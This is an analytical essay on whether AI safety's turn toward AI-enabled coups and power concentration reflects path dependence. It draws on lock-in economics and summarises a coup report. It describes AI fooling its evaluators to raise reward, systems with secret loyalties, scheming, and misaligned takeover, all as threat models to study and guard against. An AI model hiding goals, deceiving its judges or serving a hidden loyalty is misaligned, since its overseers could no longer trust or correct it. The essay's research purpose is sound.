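# The rise of concern about AI-enabled coups and power concentration, 2023–2025, as a test of path dependence in AI safety

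## What are the risks in question, and where did AI safety start?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. A fairly small community of researchers, funders, career advisers and organisations does most of it. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. For most of its history, the community put most of its people and money into addressing the danger that AI systems with unintended goals would take control from humans. Between 2023 and 2025, parts of the community turned to other dangers, particularly that a few people would use AI to take power over everyone else.

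### Five risks

In a *misaligned takeover*, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control from humans. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, gives the example of an assistant that developers train by rewarding it for output people approve of. A capable enough system can raise its scores by fooling the people who judge it, and raise them further by making sure nobody can interfere with the scoring.

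In an *AI-enabled coup*, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. The 2025 post *AI-enabled coups*, which presents a longer report, includes a short story about the director of a US government AI project. He has his AI workforce build a hidden loyalty to him into every new system. The military adopts those systems, and he then orders combat robots to surround the White House.

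*Extreme power concentration* is the wider category, in which a small group of humans gains unchecked power over everyone else through AI, by a coup or by slower economic and political routes. For example, the leading AI company's systems could replace so many workers that strikes no longer hurt anyone, and its owners could grow so rich that governments depend on them. This would count even if every step were legal.

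*Gradual disempowerment* means that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a coordinated seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of a state that lives on taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' labour, and so has little reason to keep representing them.

*Catastrophic misuse* means using AI to cause mass harm. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours worries most about biological weapons. AI could, for instance, lower the skill a terrorist group needs to make a pandemic virus. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* treats cyberattacks on their own as a lesser danger, since even very damaging ones would fall far short of causing extinction. It adds that a cyberattack might set off nuclear weapons or help someone get hold of a pathogen.

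Two tests tell most of these cases apart: who ends up in control, and whether anyone intended it.

| Risk | Who ends up in control | Did anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | AI systems | No human did, though the AI systems aimed at it |
| AI-enabled coup | One person or a small group | Yes, the plotters |
| Extreme power concentration | A small group of humans | In a coup, yes; on the slower routes, perhaps nobody |
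| Gradual disempowerment | No human in particular; economies and states that run on AI | Nobody |
| Catastrophic misuse | Possibly nobody | Someone intended the harm, but not necessarily to rule |

Extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment can begin the same way, with machines taking over the work and wages disappearing, but their outcomes differ. Kulveit and colleagues note that economists and others had mostly discussed AI concentrating power among a few humans. They add the possibility that power passes to AI systems and even those few humans lose it.

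Older writing grouped these risks differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of the misuse of transformative AI divides the field into "accident risks", such as takeover by a misaligned AI, and "misuse risks", which include both stable totalitarianism and terrorists with new superweapons. So "misuse" in an older document may refer to dictatorship rather than bioweapons.

The two tests don't settle every case. Suppose a ruler seizes power with the help of AI systems, and some years later the systems escape his control. A human is in charge at the time of the coup, as he intended, but the AI systems are in charge by the end, which he didn't intend. Commenters under *AI-enabled coups* discussed a worse version, in which the AI systems are bound to end up in control and keep the leader in place only because he is useful, while he believes he is in charge. One commenter pointed out that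 the case isn't far-fetched, because someone who plots a coup has to trust his AI systems. Most humans oppose his plan, so he can't easily use them to keep the systems in check.

The natural convention is to classify a case by who ends up in control, which makes this one a misaligned takeover that came about through a coup. But the convention doesn't help much in deciding which risk someone's work addresses, since auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties helps guard against both coups and takeovers.

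### How the field came to centre on takeover

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo humans at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence around that proviso in 2000. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first aimed to build safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers of others building unsafe AI. Burden quotes Yudkowsky's default scenario, in which the first AI to improve itself past human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

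That premise probably did a lot to determine what the field studied. If one machine will soon be able to achieve whatever goals it has, nearly everything depends on those goals, and who owns the machine hardly matters. Yudkowsky did ask whose wishes it should serve, and answered with "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would agree on if people knew more and thought better. This specified the AI's goals but left open how to stop somebody from building a machine that served only himself.

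The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its academic form. In 2003 he described an AI with the goal of making paperclips, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to intervene. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Two of his claims became standard. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a very clever machine need not be a kind one. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom collected these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Burden boils the case up to that book down to a short chain:

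- AI progress will come in a sudden jump and produce a goal-directed system able to dominate the world.
- Almost any goal such a system might have would lead to catastrophe, because of instrumental convergence.
- Building it will therefore end in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

No human villain appears anywhere in this argument.

Money and people came after the book and the success of deep learning from 2012 onwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics still regarded the subject as fringe, and the community built its own non-profits, training programmes and online forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that funders with close ties to effective altruism dominate the field, partly because they arrived early. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy,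 which has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. The article warns that in such a close-knit community, everyone's priorities can come to rest on a few ideas. That would be one way for path dependence to arise, meaning that early steps make it harder to choose differently later.

Researchers questioned parts of the founding argument in these years, including the sudden jump and whether advanced AI would have goals in the relevant sense. Some proposed other routes to disaster, including misuse and nuclear instability. But the central case survived, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, gave the most careful statement of it, in six premises that a reader could doubt one at a time. Its core claim is that very intelligent agents with flawed objectives would have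 reasons to seek power over humans, whatever those objectives were.

### What career advice looked like in 2022

80,000 Hours publishes problem profiles, articles that rate how pressing a problem is and explain how to work on it. At the end of August 2022 it released its longest one yet, on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity. The profile is a decent snapshot of the community's emphasis just before the shift. Its author wrote it for newcomers, and dozens of people from the field reviewed it or discussed it with him.

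In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the post that announced the profile, Hilton (2022) said openly that he had concentrated on what he saw as "the biggest issue", power-seeking AI as Carlsmith had described it. The table of contents has six numbered sections. The first two cover expert opinion and the speed of progress, and the third argues that power-seeking AI could threaten humanity's existence. The fourth covers every other danger, under the heading "Even if we find a way to avoid power-seeking, there are still risks". The last two cover what people can do and how few are doing it.

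Headings are a poor guide to how much space the profile gives each risk, but an outside digest gives some idea. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* spends nine paragraphs in a row on misaligned planning systems and how they might gain power, then one on nuclear war, totalitarian surveillance and AI-designed weapons together. Its author wrote it as part of an alignment exercise, which may have tilted the balance. The rulers described in that one paragraph already have power and use AI to keep their citizens obedient, and the paragraph doesn't mention anyone using AI to seize power.

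80,000 Hours later described its 2022 profile in much the same way. Announcing the replacement in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, Qureshi (2025) wrote that misaligned power-seeking had been the older article's main concern, but not its only subject.

Hilton guessed that there was a 10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and noted that some experts put it at 0.5% and others well above 50%. The 10% covers AI catastrophes of every kind, although the profile's emphasis makes it easy to misread as an estimate of misaligned takeover alone. In 2020, about $50 million went into reducing the worst AI risks. Hilton estimated that 300 people worked on them directly, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500, and that about two-thirds did technical research.

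### Spending most on a risk without thinking it the likeliest

An allocation is how the community divides its people, money and advice among risks. A probability estimate is a claim about how likely a risk is to happen. People often infer one from the other, and the inference is bad in both directions.

80,000 Hours rates problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. Likelihood alone isn't enough to decide where effort should go. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, and *r* the fraction of the risk that one more worker would remove, the value of that worker is roughly *p* × *L* × *r*. In an invented example, two risks have the same loss, with *L* set to 1. The first has a probability of 10%, but hundreds of people already work on it, so a newcomer removes only one ten-thousandth of it, for a value of 0.00001. The second has a probability of 5% and almost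 nobody working on it, so a newcomer removes one thousandth of it, for a value of 0.00005. The newcomer does five times as much good by working on the less likely risk.

*AI-enabled coups* contains an argument of this type: coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected.

The old allocation could be defended on similar grounds. In a reply to a reader, Hilton said that hardly anyone outside effective altruism worked on AI safety, whereas he thought a lot of policy work against ordinary major pandemics also helped against the very worst ones. By this reasoning, a community with limited staff might sensibly leave much of the bioweapons problem to governments and focus on AI safety, even if it thought the two risks equally likely.

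Some evidence suggests that the community never agreed on the odds. Burden cites a survey in which prominent AI safety and governance researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. Surveys of concern are even harder to use. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, 73% had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups making powerful tools with AI, and the same share had that level of concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, cautioned that respondents might find a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which.

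So the safety community may have spent heavily on misaligned takeover without misjudging the odds, and may have later taken an interest in coups and power concentration without revising those odds. The question is whether it changed its allocation between 2023 and 2025 because the reasons for it had changed, and by roughly as much, or whether the field kept following the choices a few founders made in the 2000s after those reasons had changed.

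## What would path dependence look like, and how could it be told from a response to evidence?

Social scientists use "path dependence" in a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense it means only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything, including a field that follows the evidence closely. Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) argues for keeping the term to the strict sense, in which each step in one direction makes another more likely because the benefits of staying on the path grow relative to the benefits of leaving it. Pierson quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who says the term has to mean that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high."

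The strict claim of path dependence in AI safety would be that early work on misaligned takeover made further work on it more attractive than it would otherwise have been, and that this kept people working on it. Economists first worked out how this kind of process works by studying typewriters.

### How QWERTY won

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the keyboard to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his writing machine to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon had mechanisms that couldn't jam in the same way. Some of them sold an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. The industry settled on QWERTY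 in the mid-1890s, as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's layout. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if plenty of typists knew its layout, and the more typists learned one layout, the cheaper it became for everybody. Typists couldn't easily retrain, but manufacturers could rearrange the keys quite cheaply, so they changed the machines to suit the typists.

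Research has a similar imbalance, because a funder can rename a grant programme quickly, but someone who has spent five years learning to detect deception in AI systems would need years to become a constitutional lawyer. Anyone who wants people to work on a new risk therefore has a reason to describe it as something existing researchers already know how to study.

David's further claim that QWERTY was the wrong choice is much shakier. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout paid for itself within ten days. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) found strong support for the claim that specific historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's course, but *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants met their users' needs efficiently. These findings are compatible, and the AI safety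 field could likewise have come to focus on takeover because of its history and still have been right to work on it.

### Researchers choosing between two topics

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989) models this kind of story. Buyers arrive one at a time and make a permanent choice between technologies A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Some buyers naturally prefer A and others B.

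Suppose the buyers are researchers entering a field, A is misaligned takeover and B is power concentration. A newcomer's payoff from a topic has two parts: how much she values the topic itself, and a benefit from each colleague already working on it. Take a newcomer who values B by 5 units more than A, perhaps because she thinks it is the more important risk, and let each colleague add 0.1. She chooses A anyway if

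0.1 × (number on A − number on B) > 5,

so she chooses A once its lead passes 50. In general the threshold is her preference divided by the benefit per colleague, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix that restates the model, writes as (b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>)/s.

Past that point, newcomers of both types choose A, so every choice adds to A's lead and the field is locked in. Before then, chance can matter a lot. If A-leaning and B-leaning newcomers are equally common and equally stubborn, a lead of only 25 gives A about a three in four chance of winning.

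New evidence can still reverse the choice if it outweighs the benefit of having more colleagues on A. At a lead of 200, that benefit is worth 20 units. A newcomer who leans towards B by 5 units will choose B only if evidence adds more than 15 units to its appeal, and one who leans towards A by 5 needs more than 25.

| A's lead | What the lead is worth to a newcomer | Evidence needed to win a B-leaner for B | Evidence needed to win an A-leaner for B |
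|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | More than 5 |
| 50 | 5 | More than 0 | More than 10 |
| 100 | 10 | More than 5 | More than 15 |
| 200 | 20 | More than 15 | More than 25 |

So at a lead of 200, evidence worth 10 units changes nobody's choice, but evidence worth 16 changes the choice of every B-leaning newcomer at once. An outside observer would see years of apparent indifference and then an abrupt turn, even if the evidence had built up steadily.

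The turn also takes a long time to show in the totals. Even if evidence worth 30 units sends every newcomer to B, 200 of them must arrive before the two topics are level. In Arthur's model, the people already on A never switch. If they could switch but lost, say, 10 units to retraining, those who lean toward B would do so only if the evidence were worth more than 25.

#### Where the lead comes from

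In Arthur's model, one option gains its lead through luck in the order of arrival. That probably isn't what happened in AI safety, because the field is too small, at about 300 people by Hilton's estimate. If 300 researchers with these preferences had arrived in random order, with both types equally common, there would have been less than a 1% chance of either topic gaining a lead of more than 50. A much larger benefit per colleague would change that, but a simpler explanation is that most early recruits already leaned towards A when they arrived, because Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's arguments about takeover had persuaded them to join.

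*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the article, describes a case like this as the most common in the real world. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time conditions change, the users and their equipment have adapted to the technology. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. This is the version of path dependence worth testing here, and it doesn't require showing that the founders chose badly or at random.

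#### Near and far topics

A two-topic model leaves out the fact that skills carry over better to some topics than to others. Suppose 200 people work on takeover and nobody yet works on anything else. Each of them adds 0.1 to the value a newcomer gets from working on takeover, 0.08 to the value of a nearby topic such as coups, and 0.02 to that of a distant topic such as the effect of automation on tax revenue. A newcomer who prefers coups by 5 gets 5 + 16 = 21 from coups and 20 from takeover, so she chooses coups without any new evidence. One who prefers tax revenue by 5 gets 5 + 4 = 9 from it, so she needs evidence worth more than 11 to choose it over takeover.

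With the same preferences and evidence, then, the field expands into areas close to its existing work. Levi compared path dependence to climbing a tree, where the climber can move from branch to branch but tends to follow the one she started on. A locked-in field may therefore still take up new risks readily, provided they resemble the old one.

#### When the model doesn't lock in

All of this assumes that colleagues make a topic more attractive, but they can also make it less attractive. Arthur's example of this kind of effect was hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as good dam sites run out. Easy research results run out too. If crowding deters newcomers more than colleagues attract them, newcomers drift to whichever topic is behind, and the gap between topics shrinks.

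Effective altruism builds this correction into its advice by telling people to favour neglected problems. The model should therefore use each colleague's net benefit to a newcomer. A colleague who adds 0.15 through training and contacts but removes 0.05 by taking an easy project first brings a net benefit of 0.1. The benefit can also level off. If 40 colleagues supply everything a newcomer can use, A's advantage stops at 4 units, and someone who prefers B by 5 will choose B however large A's lead becomes.

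It isn't obvious whether the benefits of extra colleagues outweighed the effects of crowding in AI safety. An extra colleague was probably a large help when the field had a few dozen people and almost no training programmes. Crowding should matter more in a field of many hundreds.

### What an extra colleague adds

Pierson takes from Arthur four conditions that produce increasing returns, and a research field has all of them: high set-up costs, learning, coordination, and expectations about what others will do.

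Skills and mentors can create path dependence through learning. Each person who gets good at probing AI systems for hidden goals writes down methods, fixes tools and can supervise the next person. A newcomer with no mentor in her preferred topic may spend a year on mistakes that a supervisor would have caught in a week.

Grant programmes take a lot of work to set up. A funder needs staff who can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and once it has such staff for AI takeover, later grants on that subject take less effort than the first. A proposal on a new subject has to wait until someone learns how to judge it.

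Shared threat models help people coordinate. A researcher who studies one step in an accepted account of takeover doesn't have to explain why the step matters, and others can use her result directly. But someone writing about how legislatures lose their revenue has to show from scratch why the topic is relevant, to reviewers who may not know the literature the paper draws on.

Reputation works through expectations. A graduate student wants a topic that employers will respect in three years, so she guesses what others will be working on. David noted that a system could win merely because buyers expected it to, and Arthur found that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse. Unlike the other benefits, such as a mentor who improves the research, reputation helps the researcher without necessarily reducing any risk.

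Pierson thinks politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are, partly because competition and learning correct mistakes less reliably in politics. AI safety has the same weakness, since a field that neglects a risk of catastrophe gets no warning like the sales a company loses when its product is worse, until the catastrophe happens.

A major difference from the keyboard case is that AI safety has one dominant funder. David blamed "decentralized decision making" for keeping everyone on QWERTY, since no typist or employer could change the standard alone. Arthur argued that a small subsidy does nothing for a technology that has fallen behind, but a large one can swing the whole market, and Coefficient Giving could probably afford a large one. If the field stayed focused on AI takeover for too long, increasing returns can't be the whole explanation. One would also have to explain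 why a few well-placed people didn't want to change its focus, or didn't think to.

### Harmless, regrettable or avoidable

Path dependence isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who doubt most claims of harmful lock-in, distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, because it was as good as any other. Their example is a man who happened to part his hair on the left once and does so for life. In AI safety, this would mean that if well-informed people reassigned everyone from scratch today, they would still put most of them on takeover, or would find that the skills developed there were just as useful for work on the other risks.

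In *second-degree* path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know, and regret it only when they later learn that another path would have been better. The founders of AI safety might have had no good way of telling, in 2000 or even 2014, that human power grabs would deserve so much attention. Liebowitz and Margolis refuse to call such an outcome inefficient, because nobody could have done better at the time.

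Path dependence is *third-degree* when it was avoidable, meaning that a better option was feasible and people had the information to see it but didn't take it. To show this, a critic would need more than an old essay that warned of AI-assisted dictators. They would have to show that funders could have found competent people to work on the problem, and that this work would have been worth more than whatever it displaced, even after subtracting everything lost by changing course.

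The degree of path dependence can change over time. Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as avoidable if a remedy was available at any point, even after the original choice. So even if the choice around 2000 to focus on takeover was blameless, failing to revisit it by 2020 could still be a mistake.

Liebowitz and Margolis think the avoidable kind of path dependence is rare in markets, since anyone who owns a better product can make money by getting people to switch. Experiments offer some support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts that participants in laboratory markets run by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan never got stuck with the inferior product. That result applies poorly to a field funded by donations. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves write that less is known outside markets, and Pierson points out that nobody can patent a better institution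 and collect the gains, which is also true of a better allocation of researchers.

Pierson also rejects their view that only avoidable path dependence is important. He argues that whether an error was avoidable matters for making policy, but much less for explaining why events happened as they did.

### Three other explanations

A shift towards coups and power concentration could have come about without any path dependence.

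The simplest alternative to path dependence is *response to evidence*. On this account, the world changed or someone made a better argument, and people would have changed their views about as much as the new reasons justified.

*Comparative advantage* means that people work where they are most useful relative to everyone else. A community that knows how to audit AI systems might work on coup risk because it can check those systems for secret loyalties, and leave election law to lawyers. Comparative advantage is hard to separate from path dependence. Pierson notes that countries with similar starting points develop very different specialities, and that their advantages often come from a sequence of events. The community's skills also have a history. If using those skills is the best way to reduce risk, comparative advantage is a form of path dependence that does no harm.

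*Fashion or deference* means that people follow the crowd or a few respected figures without weighing the reasons themselves. Deference can be sensible if those figures know more. The sign of either is that the choice of topic depends on who endorsed it. The choice should also reverse easily when the endorsement ends, because nobody has invested much in the topic.

### What each explanation predicts

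| | Response to evidence | Path dependence | Comparative advantage | Fashion or deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after the reasons change | Late, then abrupt | When existing skills become useful for the new risk | Soon after a prominent endorsement |
| Who moves | Informed people, veterans included | Newcomers and outsiders first | People whose skills transfer | People who look up to the endorser |
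| Borrowing from older work | As much as the new risk calls for | A lot, even where it fits badly | A lot, where it fits well | Mostly vocabulary |
| How far resources move | About as far as the reasons did | Less far, and newcomers more than veterans | As far as the skills stretch | More talk than lasting jobs |
| The old area | Shrinks if its relative case weakens enough | Keeps growing even if its case weakens | Keeps people whose skills don't transfer | Loses status without a refutation |

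An abrupt shift after a dramatic event could be either a prompt response to evidence or the field finally crossing a threshold, so its timing can't distinguish the two. The years before the event are more useful. If weaker versions of the same reasons were around then and drew no response at all, that favours path dependence. Dates also don't separate fashion from a response to evidence very well, because prominent people read the same news as everyone else and tend to endorse ideas shortly after it.

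If newcomers take up power concentration before veterans do, that is only weak evidence of path dependence. Veterans have to retrain, and scientists in any field tend to stay near what they know, so newcomers would also move first in a field that responded reasonably to evidence. A more telling case would be a newcomer with no retraining to do who thinks power concentration is the bigger problem but works on AI takeover because that's where the mentors and jobs are.

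Heavy borrowing from earlier AI safety work is consistent with both path dependence and comparative advantage, so the amount borrowed matters less than how well the borrowed tools suit the problem. Tools for finding hidden goals in an AI system are well suited to finding secret loyalties, but they help little in working out whether workers will lose their bargaining power, which needs labour economists. If the community had equally good reasons to study coups and slower economic routes to concentrated power, but took up only coups, its existing skills probably influenced the choice. This inference depends on the reasons being equally good, and people will disagree about whether they were.

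A simple model can show how far resources should move in response to evidence. Suppose two catastrophes would be equally bad, and each doubling of the people working on a risk does the same amount of good, which is proportional to that risk's probability. The best split of people is then proportional to the probabilities. If the probability of takeover stays at 10% while that of the other risk rises from 1% to 3%, the other risk's share of people should rise from 1/11, or 9%, to 3/13, or 23%. A rise to 12% would be in the right direction but only about a fifth of the change needed. Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from 0.5% to above 50%, so this test can detect only extreme cases.

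Growth in the old area can also mislead. If a field of 300 people, all working in the old area, doubles to 600 and 60 of the newcomers work on a new risk, the old area grows by 80% even though a fifth of the newcomers went elsewhere. Continued growth points to path dependence only if the case for the old area weakened as it grew. If the case got stronger, a field that responds to evidence would also have grown there.

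Path dependence can also operate through the response to evidence. In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) suggest that an interpretation of the world can reinforce itself when it leads to actions whose results keep confirming it. A field that pays for experiments on deceptive AI systems will collect a lot of evidence about such systems and very little about legislatures. Its members could then respond faithfully to the evidence they have, even though earlier choices determined what evidence was collected.

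### Is the idea too elastic to test?

Someone committed to path dependence can use it to explain any outcome. They can say the field locked in if it doesn't move, took a nearby branch if it moves a little, and met evidence strong enough to cross the threshold if it moves a lot. Durand and Vergne (2010) raised this kind of concern in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*. They wanted researchers to separate the process from its outcome, and to rely on simulations, experiments and counterfactuals rather than historical case studies. Their objection applies to AI safety because it is a single historical case that nobody can rerun.

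The best reply is to make the claim narrow enough to be falsifiable. Sydow and colleagues insist that path dependence is the exception and requires a self-reinforcing process. They distinguish it from *imprinting*, in which an organisation's founding conditions leave a lasting mark without such a process. If AI safety stayed focused on AI takeover only because its founders' convictions stuck, that is imprinting. A claim of path dependence has to show that each additional takeover researcher made the topic more attractive to the next. The claim would be false if mentors and grants for work on power concentration had been as easy to get as those for work on takeover, and hardly anyone had wanted them.

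Political scientists and economists outside the AI safety community also provide a rough counterfactual, because they watched the same progress in AI with nothing invested in the takeover argument. If they took up AI and concentrated power years before the community did, the community's investments may have delayed its response. If both groups took up the subject at about the same time, new evidence is the better explanation. The comparison can only be suggestive, because outsiders also differ in training and politics.

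The rise in concern rules out complete lock-in, which predicts no shift at all. But history may still have slowed the shift or steered it towards familiar topics. If it did, we should find earlier reasons for concern that drew no response, borrowed ideas that fit badly, or an older area that kept growing after the case for it had weakened. If we find none of these, path dependence explains nothing here that a response to evidence doesn't.

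## What does the AI-enabled coups report argue, and how much does it borrow from the takeover argument?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published the full report behind *AI-enabled coups* in April 2025, at the research organisation Forethought. They argue that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy. They have in mind future AI that would outperform top human experts in the skills that matter most for taking power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers.

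The argument comes down to four premises:

1. Seizing and holding power has always required many people to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI will be able to do those people's jobs.
3. A handful of people could end up in control of that AI.
4. Some of them might use it to take power.

### Why coups need people, and why AI might not

Even dictators need soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse. In the podcast episode *46* (Filan, 2025), Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so hardly anyone attempts a military coup. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power are a more realistic threat there,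 as in Venezuela and Hungary.

To estimate how many people AI could replace, the three authors start from a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI used its computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

10<sup>23</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 1 million and 10<sup>23</sup> / 10<sup>13</sup> = 10 billion

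human-equivalent workers. Each would work around the clock, nearly five times the hours of an average American employee, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. At the low end, then, the company would have a quarter as many researchers as the whole world, and at the high end 2,500 times as many. The authors think the upper part of the range is more plausible, but a lot depends on that judgement.

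### The three risk factors

The report focuses most on the premise about control, describing three ways a few people could come to control the AI.

*Singular loyalty* means that an AI workforce openly answers to one leader or a small group. *AI-Enabled Coups* presents the military as the most worrying case. A president could argue that robot soldiers should obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and current practice would support him, since today's military systems follow instructions and leave questions of legality to their human operators. Davidson told Filan that the US Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control of the military, but he wasn't confident that its text rules out a robot army loyal to the president. The report predicts strong pressure to make military AI follow the law, but warns that fear of a rival power could override that pressure, and that people may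 not have settled what the AI should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal.

An AI system with a *secret loyalty* serves someone's interests while hiding that it does. The people most likely to build one in are the leaders of AI companies, particularly once AI systems have replaced the engineers who might have noticed. The report concedes that doing this undetected in a prominent AI system would currently be very difficult. Its evidence that this could change includes experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to conceal their aims. Those experiments show that training can produce deception, but the report describes today's versions as basic and easy to discover. Detection will improve as well, so the danger depends on whether auditors keep up. They might not if the company has much better AI than they do, or gives them too little access.

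*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities. The authors expect the number of leading AI developers to fall because costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and AI that automates AI research could put one developer far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software advances alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. A developer with a four-month lead would then be ahead by something like the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Within the leading company, executives or officials could restrict everyone else's access on security grounds and keep their own.

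The recent trend has been away from concentration. The authors acknowledge that a dataset of the most expensive AI models contains four developers for the years 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since. They also note that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, got close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. They judge these points weaker than the reasons to expect concentration. They may be right, but this risk factor therefore depends on a forecast that the trend will reverse.

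### Who would try it?

*AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup. It doesn't estimate how many of them would want to. In the scenarios it presents as most plausible, the person starts with much more modest ambitions. The motive could be vanity, ideology, or a sincere belief that letting anyone else control the technology would end in catastrophe.

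Davidson admits that the corporate version is more speculative. Companies have occasionally sponsored coups, mostly rich American firms in very poor countries, but when Filan asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever used its own weapons to take power, Davidson couldn't think of a case. He explained this by saying that weapons need soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and that a country buys from several manufacturers, who would have to conspire together. Autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers, and a company whose AI designs most of the weapons wouldn't need to conspire with other manufacturers.

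### The proposed safeguards

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers write rules against assisting coups into the documents that specify how their models should behave, and into their contracts with governments. AI systems should follow the law, and those that do AI research should refuse to create secret loyalties. Independent auditors should check that the rules work, and security should be strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering.

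*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup alone. It also recommends that they avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks require it. If a capability is too dangerous to release, the report recommends that many independent groups have access to it or at least monitor its use, including the company's board, its employees, outside auditors and legislators from more than one party.

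Writing good rules for AI systems is hard because somebody has to interpret them. If the systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers gain enormous power. If the systems defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts don't pose this danger now, because a military probably wouldn't obey a supreme court that baselessly claimed the right to govern. If the systems rely on their own reading of the text, a plotter could look for a loophole. The authors don't choose between these options. They most firmly recommend putting a huge effort into testing AI systems and their rules on unusual cases.

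"AI-Enabled Coups" accepts that a leader on the way to seizing power could also remove safeguards. It replies that one person can't remove all of them, and that some leaders will consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity. It also argues that powerful people have good reason to agree to safeguards early, before anyone knows who would be in a position to take over.

### The two threat models side by side

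In the forum post that announced the report, Davidson reduced each threat model to three steps.

| Step | Misaligned takeover | AI-enabled coup | Shared or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Shared |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI | New |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group | Same means, different beneficiary |

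Both arguments start from superhuman AI, so anyone who thinks such AI is far off can set both aside. They also end similarly, because an AI system needs much the same abilities to overpower a government, and faces much the same defences, whether it acts for itself or for a general. Davidson thinks his detailed coup scenarios apply almost unchanged to AI takeover. He recommends that people who study takeover work through coup scenarios in detail to improve their own takeover scenarios, since they can draw on a large literature on coups.

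The arguments differ in their middle step. The case for misaligned takeover depends on two contested claims, that training could produce an AI with goals nobody intended and that such an AI would want power. The coup argument replaces these with claims about people and institutions: control of AI will become concentrated, existing checks won't prevent this, and somebody in control will be ambitious enough to exploit it. For these claims, the report relies heavily on political scientists who study coups, military loyalty and the erosion of democracy.

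The report borrows most directly from the takeover argument in its idea of secret loyalty. Safety researchers already worried about "scheming", in which an AI system hides goals that it acquired by accident in training. The report calls secret loyalty a close analogue, except that somebody gives the system its hidden goal on purpose.

### How important does Davidson think the risk is?

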